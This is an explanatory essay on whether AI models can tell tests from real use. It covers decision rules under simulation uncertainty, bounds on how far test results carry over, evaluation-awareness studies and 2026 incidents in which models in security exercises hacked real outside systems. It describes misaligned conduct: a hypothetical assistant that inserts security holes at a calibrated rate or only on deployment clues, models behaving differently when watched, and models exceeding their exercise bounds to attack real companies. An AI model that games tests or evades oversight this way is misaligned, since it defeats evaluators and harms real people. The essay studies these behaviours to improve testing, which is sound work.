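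An agent in this position chooses for both worlds at once, so it has to weigh what an act would do in each. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an act gains b if the world is simulated and costs h if it is real. If p is the probability that the world is real, the expected gain is

(1 − p) × b − p × h.

This is positive only if

p < b / (b + h).

For example, suppose a trainee at a power station can't tell whether his control panel is real or for practice. Pressing a button would save him a minute on a practice exercise, but on the real panel it would cut power to part of a town. If the benefit b is 1 and the harm h is 1,000, he should press it only if the probability that the panel is real is below 1/1,001. Even if he is 99.9% sure that it is the practice panel, the expected gain is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001, so he should not press it.

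So he can reasonably believe he is at the practice panel and still be right to act as if he weren't. Some AI models have acted harmfully after concluding that nothing around them was real. Even if they had good reason to conclude this, it wouldn't have been enough to justify what they did.

The rule also makes the dispute about priors matter less for harmful acts. Someone who shares Chalmers's credence of about 25% that we are in a simulation should do the act only if b is more than three times h. If h is a thousand times b, she should do it only if she is more than 99.9% confident that we are in a simulation.

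An AI system might sometimes have grounds for such confidence. Ordinary uses of a system usually far outnumber its tests, but testers often stage dramatic situations that are rare in ordinary use. Suppose users accidentally give a system 100 chances a year to steal a large sum of money, while testers stage 200,000 such chances. A system that gets a chance to steal should put the probability that the chance is real at 100/200,100, or about one in 2,000. If b is 1 and h is 1,000, stealing every time gains 200,000 in the tests and loses only 100,000 in reality.

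The calculation favours theft only because a staged theft is worth something to the system. If that value, b, is zero, the threshold is also zero, and no number of tests can make stealing worthwhile. Developers therefore have good reason to make sure that no test, however realistic, rewards the harmful act.

### Simulated people and simulators who reward

The rule assumes that the act does harm only in the real world. But a simulation may contain conscious people, and hurting them may be as bad as hurting people in the real world. Suppose an agent assigns a 10% probability to being in the real world, 10% to being in a simulation full of conscious people, and 80% to being in a simulation where it is the only conscious being. If the act would hurt people in the first two cases, the agent should compare 20% with the threshold, not 10%. So p should be the probability that the act hurts someone,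 whether in the real world or in a simulation.

The simulators might also respond to what people do. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) argues that we should base our decisions on a weighted average over the worlds we might be living in. If a decision would have different consequences in a simulation, any chance of being in one should then influence it. To estimate those consequences, he looks at the simulations people make today and concludes that perhaps the vast majority of simulations of the past will be made for entertainment.

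In his main example, someone in the future orders a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium so that he can attend it. The simulation covers only the building and lasts one night. If he gets bored and wanders into the city, the simulators may erase the people at the party and create others in the street. A simulated guest who wants to live as long as possible should therefore discourage people from leaving and make sure everyone has a good time. She also has less reason to save for retirement, since the simulation ends that night, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, since it doesn't include them.

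Hanson doesn't think anyone can know that they are at such a party. He argues that many possible simulations point in the same direction, and that anyone who might be simulated should, other things being equal:

- live more for today, because the simulation may stop early;
- care less about distant people, who may be crude programs or old recordings;
- be entertaining, so that the simulators don't switch the simulation off or drop them from it;
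- keep famous people happy, because a visitor may be playing one of them;
- lead a praiseworthy life, in case the simulators reward and punish.

He makes an exception for simulations that faithfully reproduce all of human history, including the future. Such simulations matter only to people who want to influence the real world or have real people think well of them, because they could achieve either only through whoever is watching.

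Rewards and punishments from simulators can reverse the decision rule's result. If simulators punish the harmful act, b is negative, and the act is a bad idea in both worlds. But a large enough imaginary reward could justify almost anything. If simulators reward the act with 100,000 and h is still 1,000, the threshold rises to about 99%, so under the rule, even someone who is 98% sure that the world is real should do it.

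We probably have little idea what simulators would reward. An agent that thinks a reward of 100,000 for cruelty is as likely as a punishment of the same size should ignore both. Hanson lists violence among the things that make a life dramatic but also recommends praiseworthy behaviour, which shows how easily such considerations can conflict. In an online reply, Hanson (2001) quotes Hal Finney's complaint that these speculations depend too much on the simulators' motives, and that Hanson's essay contains 21 "if"s. Mark Walker, whom Hanson (2001) also answered, suggested that if the simulators want to study people who don't know they are simulated, we ought to act as if we weren't. According to New Scientist (2002), Bostrom thought that anyone who changed their life because of the hypothesis would be "a mad loony".

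Some of Hanson's advice depends less on the simulators' motives. If some simulations stop early, a person who might be simulated has less reason to plan for old age, but the effect is small at ordinary probabilities of being simulated. Suppose saving costs 1 now and pays 3 if the world lasts until retirement. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance she is simulated, and expects half of all simulations to stop before then, has an 87.5% chance of collecting. Her expected gain falls from 2 to about 1.6, so she should still save.

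### Caring about what one will never experience

The threshold is of no use to an agent that cares only about its own experiences if its evidence would match in both worlds whatever it did. Each act would then lead to the same experiences, with the same chances, in both worlds, so no act could gain b in the simulation and lose h in reality. Dr Evil had a selfish reason to care whether he was the duplicate only because the duplicate's experiences were about to become much worse.

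An agent that can't tell the two worlds apart therefore has reason to be careful only if it cares about something besides its experiences. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) gives the best-known reason to think that people do. Nozick imagines that scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You could choose a whole life's experiences in advance. He asks whether you should plug in for life, and he thinks we wouldn't. According to *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* (Hauptli, 2013), his first reason is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

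Philosophers usually treat the passage as an argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to how well a life goes. But *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares it to a Rorschach test because readers find such different arguments in it. The point about action needs only a modest argument. If a woman turns the machine down knowing that, once inside, she would never notice anything missing, she seems to care about a difference she would never experience.

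She might just be afraid that the machine will break, or dislike such a drastic change. Everyday cases avoid this problem. People buy life insurance although they won't be there when it pays out. It gives them some peace of mind, but few would accept a cheap pill that made them falsely believe they were insured. An agent can similarly care whether a patient on its screen exists.

People have such concerns, but an AI system may not have them or act as if it did. A system that aims only for a high score has no reason to treat a real patient differently from an invented one if the score is the same.

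### How far a test's results carry over

Someone testing an AI system wants to know how often it will behave a certain way in deployment, where it does real tasks with real effects. If the system meets the same histories with the same probabilities in the test and in deployment, it will behave that way at the same rate in both. Tests rarely match deployment that closely, so testers need to know how much a difference between the histories matters.

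One measure is the *total variation distance*, d, which *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) also uses. The probability of a set of possible histories can differ between the test and deployment, and d is the largest such difference over all sets. It is 0 if the two settings produce every history with the same probability, and 1 if they have no history in common.

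A complete history includes the system's actions as well as its observations. The histories in which it steals money form one such set, so the rate of theft in deployment can differ from the rate in the test by at most d. The same bound applies to any other behaviour that shows in the history.

Suppose a company tests an AI agent that pays invoices and sometimes looks up a supplier online before paying. The testers invented the suppliers, so the agent never finds an established business during the test.

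| What happens | Share of test histories | Share of deployment histories |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't look the supplier up | 70% | 70% |
| It looks and finds nothing | 30% | 10% |
| It looks and finds an established business | 0% | 20% |

The agent looks up suppliers equally often in both settings, because its observations up to that point are the same. If histories of the same kind are otherwise alike, d is 0.2, the difference in the bottom row. An agent that diverts 1% of all payments to its own account, whatever it finds, will do so at the same rate in both settings. But an agent that diverts a payment only when it has found an established business will never steal in the test and will steal in 20% of deployment histories.

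The distance also determines how well anyone can tell the two settings apart. Suppose somebody sees one complete history and knows that it is equally likely to come from the test or from deployment. The best method is to guess whichever setting makes the history more probable. Let T be the probability, in the test, of the histories for which this method guesses "test", and D their probability in deployment. T − D is then d. The guess is right with probability T in the test and 1 − D in deployment, so on average it is right with probability

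(T + 1 − D) / 2 = (1 + d) / 2.

With the invoices, an agent can guess "deployment" for established businesses and "test" for everything else. This is right 100% of the time in the test and 20% in deployment, which averages 60%, as the formula gives for d = 0.2. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) states the same result as a lemma of the statistician Lucien Le Cam, that the two error rates can't add up to less than 1 − d.

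Small differences can add up over a long session. If a session consists of N independent messages and each differs by a distance of e, the distance for the session is at most N × e. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) uses this rule in a proof about detecting tampered models. Srivastava proves a tighter limit, 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. With a distance of 1% per message, a session of 100 messages could have a distance of up to 63%. If e is zero, the total stays at zero for a session of any length. If e isn't zero, the distance approaches 1 exponentially as independent samples accumulate, as Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. Messages in a real conversation depend on one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a day's work is generally much harder to match than a single question.

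### What a detection score implies

Testers can't calculate d directly, because they can't list every possible history. Instead, they can build a detector that scores how much each history looks like a test, and see how well the scores separate tests from deployment. Researchers often report the *area under the curve*, A, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test history scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment history, counting a tie as half. A is 0.5 for a detector that guesses blindly and 1 for a perfect one.

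The curve in the name shows what happens as one changes the score above which the detector says "test". Its height is the share of test histories the detector catches, and its horizontal position, x, is the share of deployment histories it wrongly flags. The height can exceed x by at most d, because those shares are the probabilities of the same set of histories in the two settings. It can't exceed 1 either. The whole curve therefore lies on or below a line that starts at height d, rises steadily to 1 and stays there. The area above this line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − d, so

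A ≤ 1 − (1 − d)² / 2.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove this limit in the equivalent form 1/2 + d − d²/2, for any two sources of text. Solving it for d gives

d ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − A)).

| Area under the curve | Smallest possible d | Best guess is right at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% of the time |
| 0.68 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.82 | 0.4 | 70% |
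| 0.92 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.98 | 0.8 | 90% |

In the invoice example, the best possible detector has an area of 0.67. The formula then gives a d of at least 0.19, slightly below the true value of 0.2.

A high score limits what the testers can conclude. If a detector reaches 0.92, d is at least 0.6, so the bound allows a theft rate of 0% in the test and 60% or more in deployment. The actual rates may not differ that much, because the system may not respond to the differences that the detector uses. A low score isn't very reassuring either, since a better detector might find something the first one missed. Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key could trigger unsafe behaviour in deployment that no evaluator without the key could find in a practical amount of computing time.

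Researchers have measured such scores for AI models that judge whether a transcript comes from a test. These scores put a lower limit on d for the transcripts the models judged, but the testers need an upper limit for their guarantee.

### A system that plans around the tests

Tests that a system can't tell from deployment help even if the system is trying to deceive the testers. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that prefers to write code with security holes. The company tests it 1,000 times and releases it only if it writes secure code every time. If it is released, people use it 10,000 times. The argument doesn't require the assistant to have desires or understanding, only to behave as if it aimed to write insecure code.

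The assistant can't tell tests from real use, so it has to write insecure code with the same probability, q, every time. If each security hole in deployment is worth 1 to it and secure code is worth nothing, its expected payoff is

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × q.

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing all the tests. The payoff is highest when q is 1/1,001. At that rate, the assistant has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it adds about 10 security holes on average in 10,000 uses. The tests therefore give the company a good chance of catching it, and they make it behave well nearly all the time if it isn't caught.

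In this model, if secure code in deployment is worth more than 1/1,001 as much to the assistant as a security hole, its best policy is never to write insecure code, because it would lose all 10,000 uses if caught.

The results are very different if the assistant occasionally sees a clue that could appear only in deployment. If such clues are common enough, its best policy may be to write secure code until it sees one. It then passes every test, however many the company runs. Volkswagen's diesel cars used a simple version of this policy, with software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the pollution. If the clues instead appear only in tests, and most tests contain one, the absence of a clue suggests deployment. A misaligned system may then misbehave whenever it sees no clue, and the company can catch it in the few tests without one.

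### What is hard to match

The bound on behaviour covers only the histories used to calculate d. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that rarely met snow in its tests, and a customer who drives only where it snows. If snow appears in one test drive in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 drives will include none. Each drive may be perfectly realistic, but together they don't match what this customer will encounter. Tewolde and colleagues describe a strategic version of the problem, in which a system that faces several kinds of test may misbehave in one kind but behave well in another to reach deployment.

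Real effects are especially hard to copy. An agent that pays an invoice can check later whether the money arrived, whether the supplier thanked the company and whether the company's tax bill changed. Testers can fake any one of these, but they have to keep all the fakes consistent. They could let the agent use a real bank account, but then a theft in the test would be real. If they replay records of past work instead, they have to invent what happens once the agent does something the original worker didn't do.

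Even a perfectly matched test leaves some uncertainty, because the number of runs is limited. If a system fails independently with probability f on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f is 3/n. A tester who sees no failures can therefore put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug companies use this "rule of 3" for side effects that didn't appear in their trials.

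After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that deployment often involves orders of magnitude more queries than evaluation, so a test can miss failures that are bound to occur later. The testers would need three million clean runs to lower the limit to one in a million.

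If the test doesn't match deployment perfectly, the limit on the failure rate in deployment is about 3/n + d. For the invoice agent, 3,000 runs without a failure give a limit of 0.1% + 20%, or 20.1%. Another 27,000 such runs would lower it only to 20.01%, so making the simulated suppliers more convincing would help much more.

All this assumes that the testers would recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a medical trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option to their model, in which the assistant does as much damage as it can without risking detection. A misaligned assistant would then never write properly secure code, but the testers would find no failures.

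More capable AI systems could help testers write more realistic tests, but would also be better at spotting flaws in them. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to training an image generator alongside a second program that learns to detect its fake pictures. They leave open whether convincing tests will become easy to make, prohibitively difficult, or something in between.

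## How well current AI models tell tests from ordinary use

Current AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use, so most tests fall well short of matching the evidence a model would see in real use. Researchers measure this ability, called *evaluation awareness*, by asking a model whether a conversation comes from a test, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, or decoding its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can also compare its behaviour in tests and in real use. These measurements often disagree, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or may mention the test and still behave as usual.

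### Asking the model

In 2025, Needham and colleagues published the first large measurement of how well AI models tell tests from ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half came from tests and half from real use, and each half was split evenly between chats and agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools. Nine models and, for comparison, two people read the transcripts and answered five differently worded questions about whether each came from a test.

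The score was the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Among the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. Chats were harder to classify. The best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on them, and the human reviewers scored 0.81. On agent tasks, the reviewers scored 0.996.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 746 transcripts and 12 models, including several newer ones. Needham's team had chosen their five questions for how well they worked on one model, GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions works much better for some models than others and can lower a model's score by up to 0.08. They therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to choose as many as five questions for each model from a list of 20. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini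 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored higher than the same company's older ones. All the scores are probably slightly too high because they include the transcripts used to choose the questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the older transcripts and 0.76 on the newer ones. The drop suggests that the score depends on the transcripts as well as the model, although the questions also differed.

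The bound from the previous section turns each score into a smallest possible distance, d, between test histories and real ones.

| Transcripts | Judge | Area under the curve | Smallest possible d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the 2025 study | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Agent tasks from the 2025 study | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Agent tasks from the 2025 study | Two people | 0.996 | 0.91 |
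| 746 from the 2026 study | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Because the distance is 0.68, the agent tests alone can't rule out that a model behaves perfectly in all of them but misbehaves in 68% of real agent tasks.

These scores measure how well models separate whole collections of test and real transcripts, not how well they tell one test from the real task it imitates. Tests and real conversations often differ in ways unrelated to realism. In *EvalDetectBench*, 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the real ones. A judge that called every chat a test and every agent task real would score 0.60 without noticing anything artificial. An individual test might be much harder or easier to spot than these scores suggest, depending on how carefully it copies a real task.

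Li and colleagues found another distortion by having six models judge real transcripts from one another. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more like a test, Claude Opus transcripts averaged 0.41, GPT transcripts 0.53 and Gemini transcripts 0.60. All the transcripts were real, so the model that wrote the replies should not have affected the scores, but it accounted for about 11% of the variation. A study that takes its real conversations from Gemini will therefore make the judges look worse at spotting tests than one that takes them from Claude.

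Asking a model whether it is being tested can also create the suspicion that the question is meant to measure. Some models in the 2025 study inferred that they were in a test just because they were asked. A judge also reads the whole transcript, whereas a model halfway through a task has to decide what to do after seeing only part of it.

### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can count how often they mention a test unprompted. In an early example, Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that someone had inserted a piece of text "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Li and colleagues describe later cases. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that in some sets of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations up to a third of the time. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude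 Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

A test can become unusable when a model talks about being tested too often. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge one model's alignment for this reason.

A low rate is much less informative. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but that doesn't mean they fail to recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two versions of Claude. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give its results:

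| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Test awareness appeared to fall by about four-fifths when judged only by the models' reasoning, but to more than triple when judged only by asking them.

One explanation is that Opus 4.6 recognised more tests as it worked without saying so. It might also have noticed nothing at the time and worked out the answer only when asked. Donnelly and colleagues point out that asking a model afterwards can't show what it recognised earlier. A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, because a model that calls everything a test will detect every test.

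Reading models' reasoning may become even less useful. According to the OpenAI safety report discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

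### Decoding the activations

If a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it, its activations might still show that it recognised the test. Heidari and colleagues looked for such evidence in six models with publicly downloadable parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other and averaged the differences over all the pairs. This average gives a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

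They then scored prompts from real conversations and from MASK, a test of honesty. Models process text in a series of layers, and each model's best layer separated the two sets with an area above 0.7. Several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, did worse than guessing.

Honesty tests differ from users' requests in subject and style, so the direction Heidari and colleagues found may partly track those differences. Random directions didn't separate the prompts in the same way, which they take as evidence that their direction is specific to evaluation. This is a fairly weak test, because a direction that tracked formal wording would also separate the prompts better than a random one.

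The models' answers rarely mentioned being tested. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers got a 0. The ratings correlated only weakly with the scores from the activations (below 0.19 for every model and layer).

The correlations are low partly because so few answers score above 0. Only 6% did for the model that mentioned tests most often, which limits its rank correlation to about 0.4 even if the activations pick out exactly those answers. But for most of the six models, the correlation was no better than that of a random direction, so there is little sign that the activations predict which answers will mention a test.

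The direction affects what the models write. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluation" end while a model was writing, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. In the Olmo models, the separation between tests and real conversations was present after the initial training on text, before any training in how to respond to users. Later training strengthened this separation.

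To check whether such methods work, researchers need to know which prompts a model has recognised as tests, but ordinary models don't reliably reveal this. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to write a section sign (§) in its answers whenever it believes someone is evaluating it. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional company whose models do this, then trained it further to keep using the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

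When told that it was one of the fictional company's models, the model wrote the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 14.8% of real conversations. Telling it that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3% on HarmBench and 62.1% on real conversations. The model therefore seems to connect the sign with being evaluated, but without a hint it recognises exam questions far more readily than safety tests.

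Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten directions like the one above, 22 measures based on the words that the activations make more likely, and a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about activations. None was reliably better than chance.

This doesn't contradict the result for the six models. Their activations separated two sets of prompts from different sources, which may happen even if a model never recognises one set as a test. To predict the sign, a tester needs to find out what the model recognised in each case. A specially trained model might differ from ordinary ones, but Donnelly and colleagues consider it an easy case in several respects because it relies on conspicuous cues.

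### Comparing behaviour in tests and real use

Whether a model recognises a test matters to testers mainly if the model then behaves differently. Donnelly and colleagues review several experiments on this, and the results are mixed. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of models that anyone can download and found that their answers changed very little. When Abdelnabi and Salem altered awareness of being tested by changing the models' internal activations, some models became safer and others less safe.

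These experiments all intervene in a model's processing. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) instead compares a test directly with real use, on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether six models respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

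All six models behaved worse in this test than in comparable real use, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

The six models seemed to notice the test. Depending on the model, mentions of being evaluated appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, a difference of at least 33.5 percentage points for each model. If the reasoning counts as part of the history, this difference puts d at 0.335 or more for all six without a separate detector.

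According to Hsu and Arnesen, a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. An agent that finds a warning in the middle of a programming task should normally heed it. But testers also hide malicious instructions in files to see whether an agent will obey them, a trick called *prompt injection*, and the agent should ignore these. An agent that mistakes a test of whether it heeds warnings for a prompt injection test may ignore a genuine warning because it thinks that is how to pass.

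The results fit this explanation. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%.

These figures don't show that the wrong guess caused the failures. An oddly worded warning might both make the model suspect prompt injection and be easier to overlook. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation didn't significantly change how well they did. Success rates rose substantially when the models were told the correct objective and fell substantially when they were told an incorrect one.

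So a model's beliefs about the objective can change its behaviour in a test, but it is less clear how much of the gap between the test and real use those beliefs explain. Hsu and Arnesen matched the real cases to the test only approximately, so the real warnings may also have been clearer or easier to follow. Six models are too few to show whether the pattern is general.

Models had already shown some skill at guessing a test's purpose in the 2025 study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose 93% of the time when it was told it was looking at a test and given a list of possible answers. It was right 84% of the time with only the list, and about half the time with neither. A model working on a task gets no list, so it could easily make mistakes like those of the six models. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how others will judge or monitor its behaviour *metagaming*, and notes that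 a model can metagame while being wrong about how it is judged or monitored.

The gaps also differed between models, by as much as 27.2 points, so the test could rank models incorrectly. If every model did 20 points worse in the test, the ranking would still be correct. But with gaps this different, a model could score 27 points below another in the test and be just as good at respecting warnings in real use.

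In a small, tentative experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, mentioning a test had a much larger effect. One line about testing cut the model's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The two results may be compatible, because a mention of testing might affect behaviour mainly when it also makes the desired answer obvious. A model can't tell whether to heed a warning just from knowing that the warning is part of a test, whereas hardly any tester would want it to cheat.

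### Clues and more realistic tests

In the 2025 study, models explained their guesses by pointing to particular formatting, artificial web pages, and flags (strings of text that a solver must find in security exercises). Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes named the benchmark a transcript came from. An agent's surroundings provide further clues. According to Infobae's report on a December 2026 OpenAI post, these include inconsistent tool outputs, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem to be there only to provoke a certain response. OpenAI says each new generation of models is better at spotting such things, so a setting that looks realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

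Testers can avoid many of these clues by starting from real conversations. In a method that Li and colleagues attribute to Williams and colleagues, the tester removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one, so nobody has to invent a user or a plausible problem. OpenAI has said that models don't recognise many of its tests as tests because the tests come from real use. But according to Infobae's description of the December post, a model can notice when a tool's simulated answer contradicts something earlier in the conversation, even if everything before that answer was real.

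The text of a conversation also retains traces of the model that originally wrote it. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the latest messages in a conversation, judges still scored conversations differently depending on whether they originally came from Claude, GPT or Gemini. A new model might similarly notice that the earlier replies attributed to it aren't in its own style.

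Tests based on real conversations seem to predict behaviour better than tests that people design to be difficult. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the two on 13 cases in which the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of more than 1.5. The tests based on real conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, while the difficult tests did so in seven, about as many as expected by chance. However, 13 cases is a small sample.

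Outside researchers don't have a company's private records, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses published conversations instead. WildChat, a widely used collection, may contain an unusual amount of toxic material because its users were anonymous. Some users also tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. Donnelly and colleagues note that such conversations can look like evaluations, and in a sense they are, although no developer set them up.

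Anthropic bases some of its test scenarios on transcripts of its own staff's work with the models and adds realistic infrastructure, but doesn't want to rely on these tests alone. OpenAI likewise combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Monitoring real use removes the need to imitate it, but can only find harmful actions that a model has already attempted.

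### How often a suspicion is right

A model can be good at distinguishing tests from real use and still be wrong most of the time when it suspects a test. Suppose 1% of its episodes are tests, and it has a detector that catches 80% of them but also raises a false alarm in 10% of real episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes:

- 100 are tests, and the detector flags 80 of them.
- 9,900 are real, and the detector flags 990 of them.

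Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms are correct, or about 7.5%. An alarm is eight times as likely in a test as in real use, so it raises the odds of a test from 1:99 to 8:99. That is strong evidence, but most alarms still come from real use because real episodes are so much more common than tests.

A detector with these rates has an area of 0.85, close to the scores of the best models. In a study where half the transcripts are tests, about 89% of its alarms would be correct. Its accuracy in such a study is therefore a very poor guide to how far the model should trust it in ordinary use. The models in the 2025 study also tended to say "test" too often even when half the transcripts were tests, which would produce even more false alarms where tests are rare.

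The rates from OpenAI's study give a similar result. If 1% of episodes are again tests, and every mention of being evaluated counts as a suspicion, about 16% of a model's suspicions would be correct under the most favourable combination of the reported rates (83.7% in tests and 4.6% in real use). About 2% would be correct under the least favourable combination (57.0% in tests and 23.5% in real use).

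How often an alarm is right depends on the share of tests among episodes *like the present one*. If testers had staged 90% of the chances to steal a large sum, the detector in the first example would be right in about 99% of its alarms. But if the model stole the money at every alarm, about 1% of those thefts would still be real. Tests are rare in routine work, so a model that became careless whenever it suspected one would usually be careless with real files and real people.

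## When AI models took the real internet for a simulation

An AI model can be right that it is in a test and still harm real people. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which models in security exercises reached the real internet and broke into outside organisations' systems. In these exercises, called *capture the flag*, a model has to find information hidden on a made-up company's computers. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

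Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers the first three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds the fourth and reports experiments on how the models in the first three reasoned.

| Model | What it concluded about the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
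| Claude Mythos 5 | They belonged to a simulated internet | It ran out of time while preparing another attack |
| An internal research model | They belonged to a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | The target stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They belonged to the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

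Unlike a brain in a perfect vat, these models had evidence that could distinguish a real world from a simulated one. The open internet differs from a sealed exercise in many ways, and in each run the model had between 10 and 34 hours to notice the differences.

### Mythos 5 and the year 2026

Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software, because it expected the made-up company to install it. In its reasoning, it noted that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked like those of the real internet, and that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic, its reasons were that it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites)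 and that the year on the computers was 2026.

The certificate authorities were genuine, and it was 2026. Developers train a language model on text collected up to a certain date, and people use it long afterwards. Later dates are therefore normal in real use and don't by themselves justify concluding that the world is simulated. The unfamiliar certificates were a slightly better clue, since a simulated network might use invented ones, but the model's training text could also have left out some real ones.

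Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. When 15 outside systems ran its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies checking new software. The model then got into one company's database.

### A hypothesis that absorbs every sign

It was reasonable for Mythos 5 to start out confident that it was in a sealed exercise, because the people running the exercise had told it so. Anthropic also points out that such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that a model is on the real internet.

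However, weak evidence adds up. Suppose the model starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic detail is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the details are independent, ten of them multiply the odds in favour of the real internet by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. Ten more make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely as the simulation. The details aren't fully independent, because testers who fake one thing well will probably fake others well too, so it would take more of them. But Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its run, which gave it many chances to find such details.

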